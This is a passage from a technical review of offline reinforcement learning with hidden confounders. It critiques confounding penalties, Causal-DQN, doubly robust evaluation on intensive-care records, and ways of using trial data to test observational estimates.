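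The evidence is encouraging but incomplete, because the confounding term is lower for vasopressors combined with antibiotics or ventilation than for vasopressors alone, even though the combinations also include the confounded drug. The doctor may have used the combinations in nearly the same way for diabetics and others, which would make them less confounded. Alternatively, vasopressors alone may have been rare in the records, so some of the uncertainty from the shortage of data was counted as confounding and raised their figure. Counting how often each treatment occurs in the records would help to decide between these explanations.

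### Returns under strong confounding

Pace and colleagues then ran the learned policies on simulated patients. The table gives the results at $\Gamma=46$, on a scale from 0 to 100, with 95% confidence intervals over ten training runs.

| Method | How it works | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Online learning | Tries out actions in the simulator and learns from the results | 67.8 ± 1.1 |
| Confounding penalty | Conservative Q-learning with $\lambda$ times the confounding term subtracted from each target | 54.9 ± 4.6 |
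| Re-weighting | Conservative Q-learning that gives less weight to records with a high confounding term | 44.7 ± 4.2 |
| Behaviour cloning | Learns to predict the doctor's action and copies it | 38.5 ± 4.5 |
| Penalty from filtered worlds | Computes the penalty only from worlds that respect the true $\Gamma$ | 32.7 ± 4.8 |
| Conservative Q-learning | Lowers the values of actions that the records do not support | 31.1 ± 3.5 |
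| Threshold | Ignores next actions whose confounding term is above a limit | 24.6 ± 3.4 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | Considers only actions that the doctor was likely enough to take | 18.5 ± 2.4 |
| Worst case | Uses the lowest value that any world gives an action | 18.1 ± 2.0 |

The penalty closed about 65% of the gap between conservative Q-learning and online learning, and its advantage over the other offline methods grew with the confounding strength. Both results support the method, at least in this simulator. The table does not show whether the online learner had access to diabetes status. If it did, a policy based on the chart alone should not be expected to reach 67.8.

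Copying a good doctor through behaviour cloning worked better here than using conservative Q-learning to estimate values from that doctor's confounded records. The difference isn't explained by the cloning network's access to earlier steps of the stay, which conservative Q-learning lacked because it used only the current chart. When Pace and colleagues gave conservative Q-learning the history too, its return fell to 26.9, or to 23.5 when both the value estimates and the policy used it. This fits their argument that a longer history does not remove confounding.

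### What the ablations imply about calibration

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if the true values fall inside its ranges as often as stated. High returns are weak evidence of calibration, because they also depend heavily on how a policy uses the estimates. The worst-case method, the threshold, the re-weighting and the penalty all rely on the trained world models, yet their returns range from 18.1 to 54.9.

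Discarding the eight worlds that exceeded the true $\Gamma$ lowered the return from 54.9 to 32.7, about the level of conservative Q-learning without any penalty. This is the most puzzling result, because discarding those worlds should improve a well-calibrated ensemble. Pace and colleagues attribute the drop to a poorer estimate of the uncertainty, which is plausible with only two worlds left. By the earlier calculation, the standard error of the estimated variance rises from 47% with ten worlds to 141% with two.

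The useful part of the penalty may instead have come from worlds that contradicted the simulator. The penalty would then be a rule of thumb that happened to discourage bad actions, rather than a measure of what cannot be determined from the records. Training more models until ten stayed within the limit would distinguish the two explanations.

The worst-case result suggests a similar problem. If a set of worlds includes the true one, the lowest value among them is a safe lower limit for a single decision. But over 20 steps the lowest values compound, so a badly fitted model does more damage. Pace and colleagues call the approach too pessimistic, but its low return could also mean that some of the ten models fit badly.

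The comparison also lacks a version that uses the epistemic term as the penalty. Without that version, we can't tell how much of the gain came from avoiding confounded actions and how much from avoiding rare ones. Conservative Q-learning already discourages rare actions, but an extra penalty on them might still have helped.

A simulator allows a more direct test of calibration because the true effect of the hidden factor is known. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) reports such a test in the same sepsis simulator, also with diabetes hidden. Its method estimates from the records how strongly the hidden factor could change a treatment's effect. Over ten randomly chosen trajectories with suboptimal treatment, the estimate was reliable for diabetic patients but too high for the others. The method still found policies that improved on the recorded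 treatment, though it underestimated the improvement.

### The size of the penalty

Judging by the published figures, the penalty appears too small to matter. Pace and colleagues plot average confounding terms of up to about 0.0004 in some graphs and about 0.001 in another. Even at $\lambda=1$, the largest value they considered in tuning, a term of 0.001 lowers the target by only 0.001 per step. This adds up to about 0.018 over 20 steps, while the rewards for discharge and death differ by 2.

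The penalty would affect a choice between actions even less, because only the difference between the actions' penalties matters. If two actions have confounding terms 0.0004 apart, a penalty with $\lambda=1$ can reverse a single choice only when their values are within 0.0004 of each other. Yet the penalty raised the return from 31.1 to 54.9.

One explanation is that a few actions have far larger terms than the averages show. Another is that the plots use a different scale from the rewards, and the noise estimates support this. When the final reward has a variance of 0.4, the return for a stay that ends in discharge or death must have a variance of at least 0.27, even at the first of 20 steps ($0.4\times0.99^{38}$). The plotted aleatoric uncertainty is roughly a thousand times smaller. If the confounding term was shrunk by the same factor, the penalty could be as large as the rewards.

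Pace and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 10 at $\Gamma=46$. At the lowest values the method behaved like ordinary offline learning, and at the highest the policy became excessively pessimistic. On the reward's original scale, a term of 0.001 at $\lambda=10$ would subtract only 0.18 over a full stay, which seems too little to outweigh a difference of 2. The sweep therefore also suggests that the penalties were larger than the plots imply. The paper's source code should show whether they were.

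The three-action experiment raises the same issue. The penalty has to overcome a difference of 0.12 between the estimated observed means, 0.59 and 0.47. If the penalty uses the variance, which is about 0.08 for $a_2$, then $\lambda$ must be above 1.5 for the policy to choose $a_1$. Pace and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ only up to 1. If the penalty uses the standard deviation instead, a $\lambda$ of about 0.46 is enough.

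### Worst-case learning in video games

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use bounds instead of an ensemble, and they assume no limit on the confounding. Their algorithm, Causal-DQN, modifies the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method for learning action values from images. It estimates a lower limit on the value of each action:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a)=P(a\mid s)\Big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid s,a]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}\underline{Q}(s',a')\mid s,a\big]\Big)+\big(1-P(a\mid s)\big)\Big(r_{\min}+\gamma\min_{s'}\max_{a'}\underline{Q}(s',a')\Big)$$

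The term weighted by $P(a\mid s)$ covers cases where the demonstrator, whose play provides the records, took action $a$. For all other cases, the formula uses the worst case, in which $a$ earns the lowest possible reward and leads to the worst possible state. In training, each record therefore gives the usual target to the action taken and the worst-case target to every other action.

For a single decision, this limit is the lower end of the no-assumption range. In the three-action experiment, the limit is 0.20 for $a_0$ and $a_2$ and 0.17 for $a_1$, so a worst-case learner would pick $a_0$ or $a_2$. That choice is wrong in the world that Pace and colleagues simulated but right in the other two worlds in the table.

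Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on twelve Atari video games. The demonstrator, a trained network, received the whole screen as input, while the learners received it with some areas masked. Each learner trained for a million steps, and the scores are averages over five runs. The table shows five of the games.

| Game | Hidden from the learner | Demonstrator | DQN with demonstrations | DQN playing by itself | Causal-DQN |
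|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent's paddle, score | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | Right half of the ring, score, time | 89.0 | −9.8 | −0.6 | 71.5 |
| Gopher | The gopher's tunnel, score | 5,481 | 752 | 289 | 7,327 |
| Breakout | Score, remaining lives | 219 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 131 |
| Seaquest | Score, remaining lives | 1,412 | 282 | 237 | 980 |

On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, Causal-DQN averaged 1.04 over all twelve games. DQN averaged 0.10 with demonstrations and 0.13 when it played by itself. Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven games. Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator relied on irrelevant parts of the screen.

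Confounding is probably not the main reason for these large differences. In six of the games, including Breakout and Seaquest, the mask covers only the score and the remaining lives, which Li and colleagues say should not be a major influence on play. If so, those games are only weakly confounded, yet DQN failed there too. It also failed when it played by itself, without confounded demonstrations. Li and colleagues note that this version starts to improve after about three million steps, so a million steps were too few for it.

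Ordinary DQN also has no protection against overestimating actions that the demonstrator rarely took. Causal-DQN does, because its formula gives such actions a value close to the worst case. This also pulls the learned policy towards whatever the demonstrator did most often. Li and colleagues compared their algorithm only with versions of DQN. Conservative Q-learning and behaviour cloning would have been more informative comparisons, since they discourage unusual actions without allowing for confounding.

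The experiments also depart from the theory in two ways. The lower limit assumes that the hidden factor is drawn afresh at every step, but the masked paddle in Pong moves continuously from one frame to the next. The detailed version of the algorithm also sometimes takes random actions in the game, so the training data are not a fixed set of recorded decisions. These actions act as a small experiment because they don't depend on the masked part of the screen.

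With a second, generally stronger demonstrator, Causal-DQN averaged 0.55 of that demonstrator's level, while the DQN versions averaged about 0. Causal-DQN failed in Boxing, scoring −16.9, because this demonstrator fought in the right half of the ring, which the mask covered. When Li and colleagues masked the left half instead, Causal-DQN reached the maximum score of 100. A method that is robust to confounding still needs records of useful behaviour in situations the learner can recognise.

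### Replications and comparisons between methods

A search in December 2026 found no independent replication of Pace and colleagues' experiments and no direct comparison of their method with another designed for hidden confounding, though it may have missed comparisons inside papers that cite their work. The nearest substitutes for such a comparison are their own worst-case and filtered versions, but they built both from the same trained models, and neither fully implements a rival method.

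Later studies mostly use other tasks and compare their methods with ones that ignore confounding. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Flow Q-Learning for Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend the worst-case approach to policies that can represent complex distributions of actions. They report a success rate 1.2 times that of methods that ignore confounding, a much smaller advantage than in the Atari games. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests pessimistic simulated trajectories in maze tasks, also against methods that ignore confounding.

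Some simulator studies give the learner extra help. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues built three single-decision simulators in which the records include a proxy for the hidden factor. A policy that adjusted for the proxy did about 65% better than a standard one, and its advantage grew as the confounding became stronger. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) hides the angle of a hopping robot's thigh joint from the learner and uses the confounded records to guide later practice in the simulator. Pace and colleagues' learner had neither a known proxy nor a chance to practise, so these results don't show which method would do best on its task.

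*Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (2024) calls for shared data sets on which researchers can compare methods for hidden confounding. The sepsis simulator could provide one, since its code is public and several groups already use it. A fair benchmark would need to include different worlds that produce the same records, as in the three-action example, because a method tested in only one of them can outperform the others by favouring the action that happens to be best there.

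## Hospital records with variables hidden on purpose, and clinicians' judgments

Researchers can run a similar test on real patients by hiding variables they have recorded. They take a hospital's records, delete a variable that influenced both treatment and outcome, such as age, and train a policy on what is left. Age is then a hidden confounder for the learner, but the researchers can put it back to score the policy. Unlike in a simulator, the patients and the doctors' reactions to their age are real, but the score is an estimate from records.

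### Intensive-care records from Bern

Pace and colleagues ran this test on HiRID, a public database from the intensive-care department of Bern University Hospital. *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* (2021), which supplies code for preparing the data, lists 33,905 patients. Pace and colleagues kept at most 20 hourly steps of each stay. At every step the policy decides whether to give fluids and whether to give a vasopressor, so it has four possible actions. The state contains about 200 measurements and other treatments.

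The reward is −1 for each hour the patient is in circulatory failure, 2 for the hour after recovery, and 1 for every other hour. Patients in HiRID are in circulatory failure only 6.7% of the time, and about three quarters of them never are. Most hours therefore have a reward of 1, and a policy can gain or lose points only in a minority of stays.

To create confounders, Pace and colleagues removed up to 14 variables from the training records: age, weight, sedation, surgical status and ten indicators of diagnosis. To estimate each variable's confounding strength, Γ, they sorted the records into five groups by SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure. Within each group they compared how often doctors chose an action at different values of the hidden variable, and they took the largest ratio. Γ was 48.2 for age and 3.4 for orthopaedic diagnosis.

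These figures are rough. Γ is defined for patients in the same state, but patients with the same SOFA score can differ in blood pressure, lactate and many other variables available to the policy. Some of the ratio may therefore reflect these recorded differences. The largest of many ratios also tends to be too high when groups are small. For example, haematological diagnosis has an estimated Γ of 11.6, but only 99 patients in the database have such a diagnosis, an average of about 20 for each of the five groups.

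### A reward that depends on the treatment

The definition of circulatory failure creates another problem. *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* defines a patient as being in failure when lactate is above 2 mmol/l and either mean arterial pressure is below 65 mmHg or the patient is receiving any dose of a vasopressor. Both conditions must hold for most of a two-hour window. Counting vasopressor use makes sense for diagnosis, because the drug can mask low blood pressure.

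As a reward, however, it penalises the treatment itself. A patient with a lactate of 3 and a pressure of 75 counts as in failure while on a vasopressor, but not after the drug is stopped if the pressure holds. A policy can therefore earn a higher reward by withholding vasopressors, even if the patient is no better off.

Pace and colleagues found that their penalised policy differed most from the doctors at SOFA scores of about 15 to 20, where it gave less fluid and fewer vasopressors. They consider this reasonable when a treatment's effects are uncertain. But the policies that Gottesman and colleagues examined also tended to undertreat the sickest patients, because the data lacked comparable untreated patients. Caution about confounding, a shortage of data and the reward's bias against vasopressors could each explain why the penalised policy treats these patients less. Reporting how conservative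 Q-learning treats the same patients would help separate these explanations, since it learned from the same reward without the penalty for confounding.

### Doubly robust evaluation

To score a policy, Pace and colleagues restore the hidden variables $z$ and train two networks on the full records. One, $\hat\pi_b(a\mid s,z)$, estimates how likely the doctors were to choose each action. The other, $\hat Q(s,a,z)$, estimates the value of an action under the new policy $\pi$. The score combines them:

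$$\hat V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,z)\in\mathcal{D}}\left[\hat Q(s,\pi(s),z)+\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_b(a\mid s,z)}\big(r-\hat Q(s,a,z)\big)\right]$$

The first part predicts the policy's value. The second part corrects the prediction by comparing it with what happened to patients who got the action the policy would have chosen. It gives more weight to patients for whom that action was unusual.

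For a single decision, the estimate is right if either network is right, which is why statisticians call it doubly robust. The table shows this estimate for a policy that always chooses A in World 2 of the two-action example, where the true value is 0.40.

| Which network takes $z$ into account | Prediction | Correction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only $\hat Q$ | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Only $\hat\pi_b$ | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
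| Neither | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

In the second row, the correction relies on the patients with $z=0$ who got A. They make up only 5% of all records, but each has a weight of 10, and their average reward is 0.45 below the prediction. In the last row, the score is A's observed mean. Doubly robust evaluation removes confounding only if the researchers have restored the variables that cause it.

For longer stays, the formula printed by Pace and colleagues is missing a term. The value $\hat Q$ covers all future rewards, but the correction compares it with the reward from a single hour. If $\hat\pi_b$ is accurate, the two $\hat Q$ terms cancel on average, and the score becomes the average immediate reward after one action by the new policy. The usual formula replaces $r$ with $r+\gamma\,\hat Q(s',\pi(s'),z)$, which adds the value of the next state. Pace and colleagues include this value when they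 train $\hat Q$, so the omission may be only a misprint. If their code also omits it, the published scores leave out everything that happens after the first hour.

### Scores with variables hidden

The table shows results for four of the 16 settings that Pace and colleagues tested, on a scale from 0 to 100. The penalised method is conservative Q-learning with the confounding penalty. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals over ten training runs.

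| Hidden variables | Γ | Behaviour cloning | Conservative Q-learning | Penalised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | about 200 | 59.6 ± 0.8 | 59.3 ± 0.9 | 62.2 ± 1.0 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 61.8 ± 0.9 | 59.6 ± 1.7 | 65.7 ± 1.2 |
| Weight | 8.3 | 64.2 ± 0.8 | 65.4 ± 0.6 | 66.3 ± 0.9 |
| None | 1 | 65.4 ± 0.5 | 68.2 ± 0.7 | 67.6 ± 1.1 |

In the first two rows, the penalised method's interval lies above the other two, while in the last two it overlaps with the interval for conservative Q-learning. The full results show the same split. The penalised method is clearly ahead of every rival in all seven settings with Γ of 11.6 or more, but its interval overlaps with that of conservative Q-learning in all nine with Γ of 8.3 or less. A penalty that responds to confounding should produce this pattern, which is the best evidence for the method on real records.

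Among the strongly confounded settings, though, a higher Γ does not mean a larger gain. The penalty adds 6.1 points when neurological diagnosis is hidden but only 2.1 when age is, although age has the higher Γ. One reason could be that Γ measures only how much a variable affects doctors' choices. The bias also depends on how much the variable affects outcomes and how well it can be inferred from the remaining 200 or so variables.

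Hiding all 14 variables lowers the score of conservative Q-learning by 8.9 points, and the penalty recovers 2.9 of them. Some of the remaining loss may be unavoidable, because a policy cannot adapt to a patient's age or diagnosis when those variables are hidden.

The intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because they show how much the score varies when training is repeated but not how much it would change with other patients or newly trained evaluation networks. Conservative Q-learning scores 58.6 when only cardiovascular diagnosis is hidden and 59.3 when all 14 variables are hidden. Hiding 13 more variables should make the task harder, so the higher score suggests that these other sources of variation matter.

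Staying close to what doctors did does not fully explain the penalised method's advantage. With all 14 variables hidden, its choices differed from the doctors' in 35.2% of cases, compared with 33.4% for conservative Q-learning and 19.7% for behaviour cloning. Pace and colleagues write that their policy was closer to the data than the other reinforcement-learning policies. This is true in many settings, including the one with nothing hidden, but not when all 14 variables were hidden or when age was hidden (32.3% against 27.3%).

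### Confounders that nobody restored

Pace and colleagues acknowledge that the restored variables and the state together do not include every confounder, so the scores are not free of confounding. Doctors also act on information that the records lack, which the evaluation omits because it cannot be restored. The Γ of 1 in the table's last row therefore means only that the researchers added no confounding of their own.

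HiRID could lack many confounders. *ricu* (2021), which describes software for working with several intensive-care databases, notes that HiRID contains no medical history or free-text notes. Other confounders are in the database but not in the evaluation. Pace and colleagues left blood products, drugs for heart rhythm and several other circulatory treatments out of the state, and the 14 variables they restored do not include these. They also left out whether a vasopressor was already running, which affects both the next decision and, through the definition of failure, the reward.

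A confounder that is not restored for the evaluation can make the score favour the wrong policy. In World 2, an evaluation without $z$ scores A at 0.60 and B at 0.50, so a policy that correctly avoided A would score 0.10 lower than one that chose it. When no variables were hidden on purpose, the penalised method scored 0.6 points below conservative Q-learning. This difference could be due to chance, or the penalty may have been unnecessary there, or it may have protected against confounding that the evaluation missed.

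The hidden variables may also be easier to handle than real hidden confounders. Age and diagnosis are partly reflected in laboratory values, ventilator settings and other drugs, which are still available to the policy. A doctor's impression of a patient's skin might be reflected less in these data. Success with the 14 variables is therefore only indirect evidence about factors that no one recorded.

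### Where the confounding estimate rose

Pace and colleagues separately checked the uncertainty estimate itself by comparing the confounding term for vasopressors before and after they hid a variable. The term rose more when they hid age or neurological diagnosis than when they hid orthopaedic diagnosis, which has a much smaller Γ. It was also generally highest for the sickest patients, whose age and other illnesses may affect how intensively doctors treat them.

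The comparison between variables is useful because the patients and the treatment stay the same. But it covers only three variables, and hiding an important one also makes outcomes harder to predict, which could increase disagreement between the models for reasons other than confounding. The result for the sickest patients is weaker evidence because such patients are relatively rare and the estimator counts some of the uncertainty from scarce data as confounding. Plotting the epistemic term for the same patients would show how much of the pattern that term explains.

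### What six clinicians preferred

Because scores from records have these limitations, Pace and colleagues also asked six clinicians in Switzerland and the United Kingdom, from junior doctors to heads of department, to judge 45 synthetic patient trajectories. For each trajectory, the clinicians saw 12 important variables and two treatment options, and chose the option they expected to lead to the better outcome. In one example, they chose whether to give fluids to a 30-year-old with neurological trauma and no surgery.

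One option always came from behaviour cloning and the other from either the penalised method or conservative Q-learning. The clinicians did not know which was which. They saw only the contextual variables given to the policies, which ranged from all 14 to none.

When all 14 variables were hidden, the clinicians preferred the penalised method to behaviour cloning about 58% of the time, and conservative Q-learning to behaviour cloning about 41% of the time. When nothing was hidden, they preferred behaviour cloning to both.

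Two clinicians agreed in only 66% of cases on average, where coin tosses would give 50%. If each clinician independently picked the majority view with the same probability, that probability would have to be about 78% to produce this much agreement. Even a policy that always matched the majority view would then win only 78% of the comparisons. On this calculation, the penalised method offered the better option in about 64% of cases and conservative Q-learning in about 34%, a larger difference than between their raw percentages.

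The result is also less certain than it looks, because the sample is small. If the 45 trajectories were spread evenly over the five levels of hidden information and every clinician judged all of them, each level would have 54 judgments. A preference near 50% would then have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so neither 58% nor 41% would differ clearly from an even split. The error would be larger if the 54 judgments were divided between the two methods.

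The percentages also do not measure the policies' overall quality, because Pace and colleagues selected trajectories on which the methods disagreed. They generated the trajectories by sampling each variable at random, which can produce combinations that no real patient would have.

Clinicians have evidence that the records lack, since they know what a drug does partly from training and clinical trials. But they were predicting outcomes, and no patient received either treatment. They may also have leaned towards cautious treatment, as the penalised policy does. One of them said that with information missing, "I would probably be more conservative with my treatment". Preferring the cautious option when information is scarce doesn't show that patients would do better with it.

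The two tests rank the methods differently when no variables are hidden. Behaviour cloning scored lower than both other methods (65.4 against 68.2 and 67.6), but the clinicians preferred it to both. Pace and colleagues explain this by noting that the reward necessarily differs from what doctors are trying to achieve. If so, a higher score does not necessarily mean better care by the clinicians' standards, including in the confounded settings.

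### Other tests on patient records

*Two-way Deconfounder for Off-policy Evaluation in Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes a different approach to hidden confounders in intensive-care records, inferring them and then estimating the value of a given policy. On MIMIC-III, an American database, its method ranked a policy tailored to each patient above random treatment and above fixed high and low doses. A model-based method also ranked the tailored policy first, but four others ranked the high dose above it. The paper assumes that a good method should prefer the tailored policy, and it has no true values to check this against. It also treats low prediction error on held-out records as a sign that the method has inferred the hidden confounders, but models that give a policy different values can predict such records equally well.

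*Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) studies how to assign patients to hospital wards. Its no-assumption bounds ran from nearly 0 to nearly 1 for every patient, so they gave no reason to treat one patient differently from another. Because the uncertainty was about the same for everyone, a policy that minimised the largest possible loss chose the same assignments as one that maximised the expected outcome. Pearl bounds, which use an instrument, varied more between patients, but the resulting assignments were still close to those that maximised the expected outcome.

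Randomised trials allow a cleaner version of the hidden-variable design. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* used the International Stroke Trial, which randomly assigned patients to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. The researchers deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure. They then removed blood pressure from the training records, making it a hidden confounder. Because the trial's assignment probabilities are known, they could estimate how long patients would survive under a policy without assuming they had restored every confounder.

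Their method learns the policy with the best worst-case outcome under an assumed limit Λ. It produced the best policy of the methods they compared, with its best result at Λ = 24. But the confounding they introduced was much weaker. If the four treatment groups were equal in size, the deletions left 12% of patients with high blood pressure untreated, against 29% of those with low pressure. The odds differ by a factor of about 3.1, so no chart would require a Λ above 3.1. Performance was stable over a wide range of limits, so the peak at 24 may be due to chance. Either way, the limit that gives the best policy does not reliably show how much confounding the records contain.

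## Tests against data from interventions

A randomised trial also directly checks the confounding term, because it measures the interventional value, which differs between compatible worlds. Treating patients under the new policy works too, as long as the policy uses only the chart.

In the earlier experiment that gives A to 100 randomly chosen patients, the average reward has a standard error of about 0.05, so the values 0.6 and 0.4 are about four standard errors apart. An analyst who chooses World 1 whenever more than half of the patients recover will be wrong less than 3% of the time. Distinguishing 0.60 from 0.55 with the same reliability would take about 1,600 patients, because a gap a quarter as wide requires sixteen times as many.

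When patients need several decisions, a trial's result also depends on who makes the later ones. In the earlier example with two treatments per patient, a trial that randomises the first treatment and leaves the second to the doctors would measure 0.95 for A, although A is worth only 0.85 under the new policy. To measure the new policy's value, a trial has to follow that policy to the end of the stay.

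### A lower limit on confounding strength

For some treatments, researchers have both a trial and ordinary records. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden yet quantifiable*, turn the gap between the two into a lower limit on the confounding. For each assumed limit Λ, they compute the range of average treatment effects that the records allow, from $e^-_\Lambda$ to $e^+_\Lambda$. The trial gives its own estimate, $\hat e$. Two statistics measure how far that estimate lies inside each end of the range, in standard errors:

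$$T^-_\Lambda=\frac{\hat e-e^-_\Lambda}{\sigma^-_\Lambda}\,,\qquad T^+_\Lambda=\frac{e^+_\Lambda-\hat e}{\sigma^+_\Lambda}$$

The test rejects Λ if either statistic is below −1.96, which means the trial's result lies too far outside the range to be due to chance. The software raises Λ from 1 until the test stops rejecting it. With large samples, the final value exceeds the true confounding strength at most 5% of the time.

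The same test works for A's value alone. With the exact records of the two-action example, the lower end of A's range is $0.3+0.3/\Lambda$ for the relevant values of Λ. If 40 of 100 randomised patients recover, the test rejects every Λ below about 1.5. A trial of unlimited size would raise that limit to 3, still below the true Λ of 9 in World 2. The limit stays below 9 because $z$ predicts recovery imperfectly, so the doctors' strong reaction to it causes less bias than the worst case at Λ = 9.

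De Bartolomeis and colleagues also found, in simulations with a true confounding strength of 5, that the lower limit could be well below the true value. The tests did not reject strengths above 5. The limit was closer to 5 when the hidden factor was more strongly correlated with the outcome.

They then applied the test to the Women's Health Initiative, which studied hormone therapy after menopause in both a randomised trial and an observational study. The observational study suggested that the therapy protected against heart disease and stroke, and the trial suggested the opposite. Researchers later traced much of the discrepancy to how long women had already been taking hormones. The table compares the lower limit with the critical value, the smallest Λ at which the records no longer show whether the therapy helps or harms.

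| Outcome | Women included | Critical Λ | Lower limit from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | No earlier hormone use | 1.017 | 1.052 |
| Stroke | Up to 20 years of use | 1.172 | 1.207 |
| Heart disease | No earlier hormone use | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| Heart disease | Up to 20 years of use | 1.164 | 1.224 |

In three of the four rows, the lower limit exceeds the critical value, so there is enough confounding to overturn the observational finding. The test did not find enough confounding to do so for heart disease among women with no earlier use. This result fits the medical explanation but depends on a difference of 0.008 between two estimates.

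### Bias in small groups of patients

A comparison of averages misses biases that cancel out across groups. *Detecting critical treatment effect bias in small subgroups* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests whether the trial and the records agree, within a chosen tolerance, for every kind of patient. The smallest tolerance the test accepts is a lower limit on the largest bias in any group.

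One evaluation used a randomised e-mail campaign with 64,000 customers, treating part of the data as the trial and adding known biases to the rest. When a group of about 14% of the customers had a bias of 60, the new test gave a limit close to 60, while a test of averages lost much of its power. The new test needs a flexible enough model of how the bias varies. With a linear model, it sometimes overestimated the bias.

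Two tests were applied to data from the Women's Health Initiative to check whether bias could explain the apparent heart benefit for women aged 60 or under and within ten years of menopause. A bias of 0.32 would cancel the estimated effect. The new test gave a lower limit of 0.25 for the bias, and the test of averages gave 0.11. Both limits are below 0.32, so neither test rejected the observational study. However, the true bias could still be 0.4, which would more than cancel the effect.

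*The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2025) proves that this problem is general. If a test meant to confirm that the bias stays within given limits for every kind of patient wrongly confirms this at most 5% of the time, it will also confirm it at most 5% of the time when it is true. The proof starts from any situation in which the bias stays within the limits and adds a large bias for a very narrow range of patients, such as those with blood pressure between 71.300 and 71.301. A trial is unlikely to include anyone in that range, so its data look the same in both situations.

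The theorem applies when patients differ in features that vary continuously. In the two-action example, all charts are the same, so a trial limits A's value from above as well as below. Even then, the trial sets no upper limit on the confounding strength, because doctors could react very strongly to something that hardly affects recovery. Fawkes and colleagues show that a trial can set upper limits on the bias if we assume that the bias changes gradually from one kind of patient to the next. A trial can therefore show that an ensemble's range is too narrow, but showing that the range is wide enough for everyone requires an assumption of this kind.

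### Other reasons why a trial and records disagree

All these tests assume that patients with the same recorded features respond alike in both studies. If they don't, the tests count the difference as confounding. People may also enter a study for reasons related to their outcomes (selection bias).

Demirel, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies*, try to tell these causes apart by looking at which patients have the largest bias. For a hidden confounder whose two values are equally common, the bias in the average outcome of treated patients has the size

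$$\frac{|p^Y_1-p^Y_0|\;|p^A_1-p^A_0|}{2\,(p^A_1+p^A_0)}$$

Here $p^Y_z$ is the chance of a good outcome with the treatment and $p^A_z$ is the chance of getting the treatment. In World 2 the formula gives $0.5\times0.8/2=0.2$, which is the gap between A's observed mean and its value.

A hidden factor that influences doctors' choices also makes those choices harder to predict from the chart. If confounding causes the bias, the bias should be largest where both treatment and outcome are hard to predict. If selection causes it, it should be largest where both study entry and outcome are hard to predict. If it arises because the two populations differ, it should depend only on how hard the outcome is to predict. The formal guarantees assume, among other things, that the hidden factor is unrelated to the recorded features, which would rarely be true in a hospital.

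For the hormone data, De Bartolomeis and colleagues treat earlier hormone use as a hidden confounder, but Demirel and colleagues attribute the original discrepancy to selection. In their account, women who had started hormones and had no early trouble were more likely to enter the study. The limits of about 1.2 for the full data may therefore partly reflect selection, which the confounding term does not cover.

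### Coverage when the policy changes

Conformal prediction turns a model's predictions into ranges. It measures the model's errors on cases set aside from training, then makes the ranges wide enough to contain a chosen share of those cases' outcomes, such as 90%. If new cases come from the same distribution, the ranges will contain at least 90% of outcomes on average, even if the model is poor. The share of outcomes inside the ranges is called coverage.

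A new policy leads to different situations and actions, so coverage can fall although the model has not changed. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, correct for this by giving each set-aside case the weight

$$w(s,a)=\frac{d_{\pi}(s)}{d_{b}(s)}\times\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}$$

The first fraction compares how often the new and old policies reach state $s$, and the second compares how often they choose action $a$ there. When the weights are unknown, a classifier trained to distinguish situations under the new policy from those under the old one can estimate them. Coverage then falls short of the target by at most the total variation distance between the intended distribution and the one the estimated weights produce.

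The test used a published model that predicts what a robot arm's camera will see next. Calibration and test cases both came from 192 recorded movements. The calibration cases favoured small movements, and the test cases favoured large ones, where the model makes larger errors. The target was 90% coverage.

| Strength of the shift | Coverage without weights | Coverage with estimated weights | Effective number of calibration cases |
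|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

The last column shows how far the correction reduces the effective number of cases. At the strongest shift, a few cases carry most of the total weight. Capping the weights at 5 raised the effective number from 73 to 125 but lowered coverage to 83.8%.

The experiment is easier than real use, because the robot never carried out a new policy and the shift depended on a single known feature. More importantly, the method assumes that the same action in the same state leads to the same distribution of outcomes under both policies. Hidden confounding violates this assumption. In World 2, evaluating a policy that always chooses A would double the weight of every record of A, whether or not the patient recovered. The weighted average would still be 0.6, although the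 true value is 0.4.

*Conformal Counterfactual Inference under Hidden Confounding* (Chen, Ton and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem with a small set of randomised data. Its classifier distinguishes randomised cases from ordinary records using the outcome as well as the patient's features. In World 2, the ideal weights for A are $0.4/0.6$, or 0.67, for patients who recovered and $0.6/0.4$, or 1.5, for those who did not. The weighted average is then 0.4, which is correct. The method can give narrower ranges than the randomised data alone, but its coverage guarantee weakens as the error in the weights grows.

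However, these ranges are for individual outcomes, and covering those outcomes well provides little information about an action's average value. In the two-action example, a range with 90% coverage has to include both recovery and non-recovery. It always contains the outcome in both World 1 and World 2, so its coverage is the same whether A is worth 0.6 or 0.4.

### Using confounded records to guide later learning

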